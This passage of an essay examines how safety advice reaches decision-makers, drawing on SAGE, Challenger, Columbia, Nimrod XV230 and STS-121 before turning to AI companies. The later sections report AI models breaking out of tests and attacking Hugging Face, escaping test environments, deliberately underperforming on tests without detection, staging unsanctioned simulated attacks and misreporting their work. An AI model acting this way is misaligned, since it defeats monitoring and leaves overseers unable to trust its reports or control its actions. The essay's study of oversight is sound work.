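Hallett left responsibility for policy with ministers. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports her finding that governments had clear and compelling advice to impose a lockdown but failed to act promptly. In its response, the UK government listed a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy "in a transparent, methodical way". In its later report on vaccines, the Inquiry found that compulsory vaccination for care workers was a political decision that did not rest on clinical advice, according to The Independent's *Mandatory vaccine decisions ‘political and not led by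 clinical advice’* (2026). Ministers are entitled to make political decisions, but they then have to defend them as their own.

SAGE's members seldom learned what had happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired its behavioral subgroup, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Hallett recommended regular feedback. Safety staff need it too, because if they never hear why the board released a model, they can't tell whether the board doubted their estimate or accepted more risk.

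### What do the neutral advisers have in common?

The table lists how the main advisers have worked, and whether someone had settled the goal before they gave their advice.

| Adviser | What the decider gets | Had someone settled the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Estimates and options | No |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Options | No |
| GAO, when it audits | Recommendation | Yes, usually in law |
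| Federal Reserve staff | Options | Mostly: employment and stable prices |
| Australian central-bank staff before the reforms | Recommendation | Mostly: employment and stable prices |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Recommendation | Often not |
| JCVI, on 12 to 15 year olds | Recommendation within its remit | Yes, the children's health |
| SAGE | Consensus on the science | Not clearly |

The neutral offices of Congress serve both parties, and today's minority may control their budgets in two years. If they recommended a tax cut, they would be taking a side in a dispute they are supposed to inform. SAGE didn't serve rival parties in the same way. But ministers had to weigh illness against jobs, schooling and liberty, and SAGE's scientists had no authority to make that choice for them.

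GAO and the vaccination committee can make recommendations more easily because they apply a standard that someone else set. FDA committees similarly judge whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve. Such advisers still make value judgements, as the vaccination committee did about safety, but they make fewer and can explain which standard they applied.

The two central bank staffs have very similar goals but chose different forms of advice, so an agreed goal doesn't determine whether staff recommend or stay neutral. The Joint Chiefs also break the pattern by making recommendations even when the country is bitterly divided over a war, probably in part because the military has to carry out the decision. A president needs to know whether the people who will fight a war think it can succeed. Safety staff often run the monitoring and other safeguards after a release, so a board has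 a similar reason to ask whether they think the safeguards will hold.

A company board isn't usually divided into parties that take turns in power, so its safety staff don't usually have the Congressional Budget Office's strongest reason to stay neutral. But if the board hasn't decided how much risk it will accept, staff have no standard like the one that makes an auditor's recommendation easy to defend. The board can provide one by setting a risk limit before the tests. Until it does, staff could follow the vaccination committee's example by recommending an action on safety grounds, stating which consequences they haven't taken into account, and suggesting who should weigh them.

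## What happened when safety advisers in aviation and spaceflight spoke or stayed silent?

The decision-maker heard a clear recommendation against going ahead for only one of the four flights in this section. He overruled it, and the crew came home safely. Twenty-eight people died on the other three flights. In one case, managers reversed the advisers' recommendation; in another, engineers never got a clear request to the people in charge; and in the third, the adviser approved reports without reading them.

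Those three cases are well known because they ended in disaster. Few organisations hold an inquiry into a warning that proved unnecessary, so the cases can't show how often safety advisers are right or how often overruling them ends badly. They are better evidence of how advice gets lost, because investigators questioned the people involved and collected their charts and e-mails.

### Challenger: managers reverse a recommendation

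On the afternoon before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C). They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the boosters' segments. NASA had known since 1982 that failed seals in a joint could destroy the shuttle.

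According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, engineers knew that soot had leaked past some of the O-ring seals during the coldest earlier launch, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). They thought that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly. But soot had also leaked, in smaller amounts, during a launch at 75°F. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, although he had been trying to get the data since October.

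In the first of two conference calls with NASA, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol gave the opinion that NASA should delay the launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy project manager at NASA, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, who was also on the call, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. Thiokol was much clearer in the second call, when its head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F.

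Two NASA officials objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled", but that he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Hardy's promise gave Thiokol almost a veto, so a NASA manager who wanted to launch the next morning needed Thiokol to reverse its recommendation. Mulloy later denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider.

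Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs. A senior executive, Jerry Mason, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend launching. Thiokol announced the recommendation when it rejoined the call. Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had stopped arguing because he believed managers had a right to decide after hearing an engineer's case.

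But the managers with the final say over the launch never heard from an engineer. Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle program, and Jesse Moore, above him, was responsible for the launch. Neither knew that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 that night and warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he didn't mention the O-rings. He thought his own level of management had resolved the problem and no launch rule had been broken.

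Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision-makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. That conclusion rests partly on what officials said after the accident. William Lucas, who headed the NASA center responsible for the boosters, testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers almost unanimously opposed the launch, but by then it would have been hard for him to say anything else.

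Even so, the case shows that a decision-maker can learn little from a recommendation without knowing how it was reached. Aldrich would have learned more from the engineers' charts with no recommendation than from being told that Thiokol recommended launching.

### Would Challenger's decision-makers have listened?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had seen damage to the O-rings on flight after flight, studied it each time, and concluded that it was acceptable. She called this gradual process the "normalization of deviance". She rejected the popular explanation of the accident, that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. On the night before the launch, NASA's managers demanded the kind of numerical evidence that was standard in their engineering culture, and the engineers didn't have it.

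Some of the Rogers Commission's evidence supports her. Boisjoly copied his main chart word for word from an earlier presentation that had explained why it was reasonable to keep flying. Mulloy had placed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the joint as an acceptable risk. But it put more blame on poor communication, on managers who played down the problem in briefings, and on a structure that let safety problems bypass top managers.

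The two accounts imply different remedies. If the Rogers Commission was right, NASA mainly needed to get the engineers' objection to Moore and Aldrich. If Vaughan was right, Moore and Aldrich might have asked the same questions as Mulloy, received the same unsatisfying answers, and launched anyway. Company directors could fall into the same habit and hardly notice a 4% risk in the sixth memo after accepting it on five releases without an incident.

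No one can know whether Aldrich would have listened. But Mulloy was already calling him and could have told him in a minute, so that doubt is a poor reason for not telling him.

### Columbia: a request gets lost

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam about the size of a suitcase fell off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't see what damage it had done. Several of them wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

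The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, according to the text of its report on Spaceflight Now. None of the requests reached the mission's managers as a clear recommendation. The board's *Decision Making at NASA* describes how Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the analysis of the impact, e-mailed a manager in his own department to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help, so the request went up through the engineering department instead of to the managers running the mission.

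Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, reported that the leader of the mission management team didn't know about the three requests for images. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives a slightly different account. The leader, Linda Ham, heard that somebody had approached the military, asked other managers whether they needed images, and ended the request when none said they did. She didn't ask the engineers who were studying the impact. Rocha drafted an angry e-mail about the lack of images but didn't send it.

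The engineers then had to estimate the damage without seeing it. They concluded that the foam could have badly damaged the wing's heat-resistant tiles but probably hadn't made the shuttle unsafe. Their evidence was much weaker than this conclusion suggests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the title of one slide suggested the test data erred on the side of caution, while the last line showed that the foam was far larger than anything tested. The slide gave its volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. The managers heard a short spoken summary and treated the damage as something to repair after the flight.

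Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February because foam had made a hole in its wing. All seven crew members died. Furniss reports that Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, said before its report was finished that it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome. NASA later studied the question for the investigators and judged that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew if managers had learned of the damage early enough. The rescue would have been difficult and dangerous, but the request for images could have mattered a great deal.

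Unlike Thiokol's engineers, Columbia's engineers didn't know enough to say what managers should do about the danger. They could still have recommended a way to find out, such as getting images of the wing before the shuttle returned. Safety staff who can't say whether a risk is 1% or 10% are in a similar position. They may have no view on whether to release the model, but a strong view that the board should wait for another test before deciding.

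The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered NASA's management practices "as much a cause" of the accident as the foam, according to Spaceflight Now. It also found that political, budgetary and management decisions had shaped the disaster much as they had shaped Challenger. This is close to Vaughan's view, and it means that a better e-mail from Rocha might not have been enough.

### Nimrod XV230: an adviser signs without reading

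On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, later said the cause was leaking fuel that ignited on a hot, exposed pipe (Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). BAE Systems, one of the companies he blamed, said the cause would "never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

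The danger should have come to light between 2001 and 2005, when BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the aircraft's "safety case", a set of documents that identifies the ways an aircraft could suffer a catastrophe and explains how to prevent each one. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

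QinetiQ knew much less than it should have. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that its task manager signed off BAE Systems' reports, or approved their signing off, without reading them. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open, meaning nobody had yet shown how to control them. It didn't make this clear at the meeting where it presented the work to its customer as finished. QinetiQ's representatives were there and raised no effective objection. The ministry accepted the work, and its own team completed the safety case without finding the fire risk.

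The ministry could learn nothing about the aircraft from QinetiQ's approval, because QinetiQ would have given it whether the reports were good or bad. The approval did harm if it made the ministry feel that someone had checked. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's team hadn't read the reports carefully either, and had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the ministry "outsourced its thinking". Many people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

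In this case, a rule requiring neutral advice might have helped. An adviser can write "we are content with the safety case" without opening it, but would find it harder to write "BAE Systems has left 40% of the hazards open" without reading at least part of it. An official who saw that figure could hardly have thought the work was finished. A board told that "safeguards are sufficient" should also ask which risks remain open and who read the test results.

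Another warning had come in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". According to his statement of December 2009, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations after the inquiry and created an independent authority to oversee the safety of military aircraft.

### STS-121: the administrator overrules his advisers

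In June 2006, NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for mission STS-121. The fuel tank still had foam-covered brackets, known as ice-frost ramps, that could shed foam as Columbia's tank had. The largest piece known to have come off the ramps weighed 0.09 pounds (about 40 grams). Engineers' models suggested that a piece of up to 0.2 pounds might come off and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. NASA had tested a new design in a wind tunnel, but it performed worse than the old one.

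At a two-day review, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both recommended against flying. Both men crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the certificate that senior officials sign before a launch. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the shuttle, but that he wouldn't appeal, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). O'Connor wrote much the same.

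They weren't the only ones to object, and NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a group of propulsion engineers who called the risk unacceptable. But another NASA official, John Shannon, thought the press had somewhat misrepresented the two men's position. According to Spaceflight Now, he said that when asked as specialists whether they would change the ramps, they had said yes, but that nearly everyone understood the case for flying once they had heard it. The two men's notes were arguably closer to a conditional recommendation that NASA should wait if it cared mainly about the shuttle but could go if it cared mainly about the crew.

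NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had attended the review and decided to launch. He explained why at a press conference, recorded in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). Shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps, which had never caused the loss of a shuttle. He thought the engineers' models overstated the danger. If foam did damage Discovery, the crew could wait on the space station for repairs or rescue. He also wanted to finish building the station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and accepted that another major accident would probably end the program.

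Griffin's argument from the 114 flights is weaker than it sounds. NASA's engineers had classified catastrophic damage from the ramps as "probable", which meant that it would probably happen over about 100 flights. Suppose that means a 50% chance. The risk on each flight would then be about 0.7%, and the shuttle would still have a 45% chance of flying 114 times without such an accident:

(1 − 0.007)^114 ≈ 0.45

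So the record was compatible with the engineers' classification. His point about the crew was stronger, and O'Connor and Scolese agreed with it, but a rescue shuttle would have needed the same type of tank with the same ramps. O'Connor admitted that launching one would have been a difficult decision (Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*).

The two men had little left to appeal, since any appeal would have gone to Griffin. O'Connor told reporters that the risk was "just barely" unacceptable. He thought it was too high for the shuttle program's managers to accept, but that the administrator had the authority to accept it. His recommendation against flying therefore helped get the decision to the right person. Griffin told the press conference that "advisors advise" and the administrator has to decide. He said he hadn't tried to change anyone's mind.

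Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July, but this is almost no evidence that Griffin was right. If the risk of catastrophic damage from the ramps was 0.7%, O'Connor and Scolese would also have expected a safe landing. Even at a risk of 10%, Discovery would probably have come back. Safe returns were similarly weak evidence before the Challenger accident, when Mulloy waived the O-ring restriction for six flights and all of them returned.

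It's fairer to judge Griffin by how he made the decision. He heard the objections from the people who held them, gave reasons that others could check, and took responsibility. NASA has since adopted a formal procedure for dissent, but officials could already disagree openly and in writing, as they did in this case.

### Why did the same kind of advice lead to such different decisions?

Like Thiokol's engineers, O'Connor and Scolese recommended against a launch and gave technical reasons, and managers launched anyway. Griffin knew that he was overruling his advisers, but Moore and Aldrich didn't know that the engineers had objected.

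| Case | Was the advice explicit? | Did it reach the person deciding? | What did people have to prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Yes, until managers reversed it | No | Engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe |
| Columbia | No, the requests for images were informal | Not clearly | Engineers had to show that they needed the images |
| Nimrod XV230 | Yes, but the adviser approved without reading | Yes | BAE Systems was meant to show that the aircraft was safe, but nobody checked properly |
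| STS-121 | Yes, in writing | Yes, in person | Griffin had to justify accepting a risk that NASA had classed as unacceptable |

The explicit recommendation against launching Challenger didn't inform the decision-maker, because it passed through managers who could change it and reached the top only as "launch". OpenAI's board committee could miss a recommendation in the same way unless the Safety Advisory Group sends it directly to the committee. Columbia's engineers had no final recommendation to pass on, so direct reporting would have to cover bad news as well as advice.

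Speaking directly to the decision-maker also makes it harder for advisers to assume that someone else has passed on their concern. Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle program in 2006, recalled that before the Columbia accident some people would leave a review and complain in the hallway that they hadn't understood why it was safe to fly. According to NASA, he said that in the STS-121 review they asked their questions in the room. Hale was defending his own program, but the two crossed-out certificates support his account.

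The last column of the table may matter most. Before a launch, contractors normally had to show NASA that the shuttle was ready to fly. Lund testified that on the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol instead found itself trying to prove that the booster wouldn't work, and couldn't. He didn't notice the change until days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove. Most of Challenger's booster joints held, so any proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

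Columbia's engineers faced a similar problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they needed images of the shuttle to prove it was in danger, but managers wouldn't get the images until the engineers had proved it.

The same thing could happen with an AI release. Suppose the board's limit is 6%, and the staff's three methods put the risk at 2%, 4% and 7%. If the staff must prove that the risk is above 6%, they can't, and the company releases the model. If the product team must prove that it's below 6%, they can't either, and the company holds the model back. The evidence is the same in both cases, so whoever decides which side must prove its case largely decides whether the company releases the model.

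Neither rule is always right. NASA could never have flown the shuttle if it had demanded proof that nothing would go wrong, and a company that demanded the same proof would never release a powerful model. But the board should choose the rule before anyone sees the results. Otherwise an impatient executive can reverse it during a meeting, as happened to Thiokol, and perhaps no one will notice.

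## What has happened when AI safety staff spoke or were bypassed?

Outsiders know much less about safety advice at AI companies than at NASA, because no official inquiry appears to have reconstructed an AI company's release decision. The evidence consists mostly of company announcements, leaked messages and accounts from one side of a dispute. Most of it comes from OpenAI, where staff and former directors have often spoken publicly, so it can't show whether OpenAI treats safety staff better or worse than its rivals do.

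### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2022 and 2023

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to review important releases. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reported in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's directors discussed three controversial additions to GPT-4 that winter. Sam Altman told them that the safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

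At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, one of OpenAI's directors heard about this from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting in which neither Altman nor the company's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024, Microsoft at first denied it but then confirmed that the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

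Microsoft has admitted that the review was skipped. But the allegation that Altman misinformed the directors comes largely from people who later fired him.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes reports that Altman had misled one director into believing that another wanted Helen Toner removed from the board. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and he returned within days.

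Toner said in a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that an independent review had found that the old board didn't fire Altman over product safety or security. Both could be right, since the directors could have been given inaccurate information about safety and still fired Altman for other reasons. The review also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to Transformer, though, the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

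If Hagey's account is accurate, the joint safety board had reached a decision on each addition, but the directors heard about those decisions from a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. The directors needed a copy of the decisions more than a recommendation.

### GPT-4o and the disputes of 2024

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to test a new model, GPT-4o, in about a week so that the company could launch it in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators told OpenAI that the public needed to be able to trust its safety testing and employment practices, among other things.

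The Post reported pressure on the tests, but it didn't show that staff had advised against the launch. OpenAI later rated the model's overall risk as "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release. But staff who have only a week to test a model may honestly report a 4% risk when another month of tests would have shown 9%. This can happen whether or not they recommend a decision. A fixed launch date can also put them in the position of Thiokol's engineers, who found they had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

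Several safety researchers left OpenAI that spring. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superhuman AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo gave up equity so he could criticise the company. He told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

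Leopold Aschenbrenner's case bears more directly on advice to a board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said he had received a formal warning for sending some directors a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a major reason for the firing. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. The company had accused him of leaking. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

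In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and asked for an anonymous way to raise those concerns with company boards, regulators and an independent organisation. But they gave few details of what they had seen, which Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised.

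### Two employees ask for better monitoring

The best-documented case of OpenAI rejecting a safety warning comes from 2026. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next, reports that two employees e-mailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

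The Times saw the messages, so this case doesn't depend only on memory. OpenAI's spokesman didn't deny the exchange in the comments the Times published. He said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI had also missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

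Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that when OpenAI replayed the incident in October with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests better monitoring could have helped, which supports the employees. But OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what had gone wrong, and they may differ from what the two employees had in mind.

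As with Challenger, staff warned managers and the managers put the schedule first. None of these reports shows that a director saw the e-mails. The executives may have had good reasons to accept the risk, but the directors couldn't question those reasons if nobody told them about the warning.

### Who advised on Astra?

OpenAI has published more about Astra than about most of its release decisions, but it has explained its evidence much better than its advice.

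| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | Whom it named as adviser or decider |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | Nobody; it cited internal tests and expert assessments |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical; after delays to parts of its development and release, the safeguards were sufficient | Nobody |
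| 3 September | It was releasing the model | Nobody |
| 28 September | It would not release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody; the head of safety systems explained the reasons |

OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after reaching its conclusion. It released the model less than four weeks later.

OpenAI based its case for release partly on how much Astra had improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

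But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. Directors could reasonably have read the evidence as a reason to release or to wait. An improvement on the last model doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI's announcements gave no probability of severe harm that could be compared with a limit.

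The British government's AI Security Institute later reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the result doesn't prove that the safeguards were insufficient, but it shows that a board can hear quite different things about a model's behavior depending on who chose the tests.

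GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of safety findings stopping a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones, so holding it back meant forgoing a real improvement.

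The decision was also costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that no private company should be the one to make it.

Neither OpenAI's posts on Astra nor Jain's published remarks mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The group probably found the safeguards sufficient, because OpenAI's announcement repeats the phrase "sufficiently minimize" from the company's rules. But the rules also let executives decide without the group. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the group recommended either decision, whether any member disagreed, whether the committee asked for the delay, or whether the company followed its advisers. Even if Jain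 recommended holding GPT-6.1 Astra, the executives may have already reached the same view from the test results.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI was investigating a leak about Astra's design, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

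The two sides disagree about the reason:

- Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his belief that the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its models think.
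- Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's inbox. She had asked the company to remove that access, and she reported the mistake when she opened a sensitive e-mail.
- OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not published details.

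On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

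OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Zvi objected that OpenAI would have said so even if it didn't. OpenAI's conduct since then is somewhat better evidence. The researchers feared that the company would use the firings to end its work with METR, but later that month it described a pilot that had embedded researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. In November the company agreed on terms with more outside assessors.

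Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have privacy reasons for withholding it, but a company that wanted to hide retaliation would withhold it too. The case is only weak evidence that recommending a decision is dangerous. Balesni had proposed inside OpenAI that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and had discussed the proposal with a board member. But OpenAI's stated complaint was about how the three handled information, and staff could face that complaint even if they never recommended anything.

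An earlier dismissal is more relevant to the question because the person fired had taken a position on a release. In early 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The reason for this firing is also disputed. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

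### Anthropic and Meta

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR reported on the Hugging Face attack, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He complained that the big AI companies weren't doing enough about the risk. The published accounts don't describe him advising Anthropic's board against a particular release, so his case is better evidence about resigning than about recommending a decision.

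Anthropic has since given METR "employee-like access" to its systems. It told employees they should share information with METR, except for categories such as model architectures, which it thought likely to leak. This is the kind of clear rule the OpenAI researchers wanted. But a new architecture can make a model harder to monitor, so the rule could prevent staff from discussing an important danger with METR.

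Members of Meta's safety staff objected to chatbots that could have romantic conversations with minors, according to internal documents that the state of New Mexico filed in a lawsuit over child safety. Reuters reported on the documents in January 2026. In one message, an employee wrote that the team had pushed for parental controls but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta said the state had cherry-picked the documents, and that they showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

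If the documents are representative, Meta's staff recommended safeguards and Zuckerberg, who had authority over the product, rejected them. The public learned of this only because a state sued. Zuckerberg also chairs Meta's board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so the safety staff had hardly anyone above him to persuade.

### How does recommending compare with going public or resigning?

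The board can still act on a recommendation before the release. Staff can include confidential test results in it, answer questions, and change their advice if the safeguards improve. Someone who goes public usually has to leave out the confidential evidence, as the "Right to Warn" signatories did, and someone who resigns won't see the next set of results.

However, going public can reach people who would never have seen a memo. The two employees' e-mails apparently changed nothing at first, but members of Congress asked about them after the Times published the story. Resigning can also make a warning more persuasive. A director who suspects that staff exaggerate may take Kokotajlo more seriously because he gave up money to speak. But an employee can resign only once, and the company loses someone who might have objected to the next release.

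These cases can't show which method works best, because firings and resignations make the news, while companies rarely announce that their staff talked them out of a release. Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had delayed models, which suggests that unpublicized successes happen, but his testimony doesn't show how often staff prompted the delays.

### What does fear of dismissal do to candour?

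Fear can stop staff from giving the board findings as well as recommendations. Suppose two employees know that a monitoring system failed its last test, and each has an 80% chance of telling the board. If they decide independently, the chance that neither tells the board is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If a colleague's dismissal halves each employee's chance of speaking to 40%, the chance that the board hears nothing rises to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. In practice it would probably be higher, because if one employee is afraid to speak, the other is likely to be afraid too.

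Some evidence suggests that OpenAI employees are afraid to speak up about safety, though it comes mostly from people with a grievance. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI's research leaders said that highly critical debates about safety happen there every day.

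Staff were willing to speak before the firings. In July 2026, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the researchers' letter as reported in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the only person to tell a board to stop a release.

Neutral advice gives staff only limited protection, as the Congressional Budget Office's experience showed. Staff who make a recommendation only when they are alarmed stand out more than staff who must make one for every release. Employees can be afraid to speak even if OpenAI did not retaliate. If they don't know why it fired three colleagues, they can't tell which conversations are safe, and some will avoid ones the company would have welcomed.

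## How can a board hear a recommendation without simply adopting it?

A board can control when its directors read a recommendation, what they read alongside it, and whom they can question about it. Nobody appears to have tested these arrangements on the release of an AI model, so the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, hiring and other industries.

### Should directors write down their own view first?

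The simplest way is for each director to write down her own choice and her reason for it before reading the staff's recommendation, which is the first step of the deference test described earlier. This is meant to stop directors from adopting the staff's or the chair's view before forming their own.

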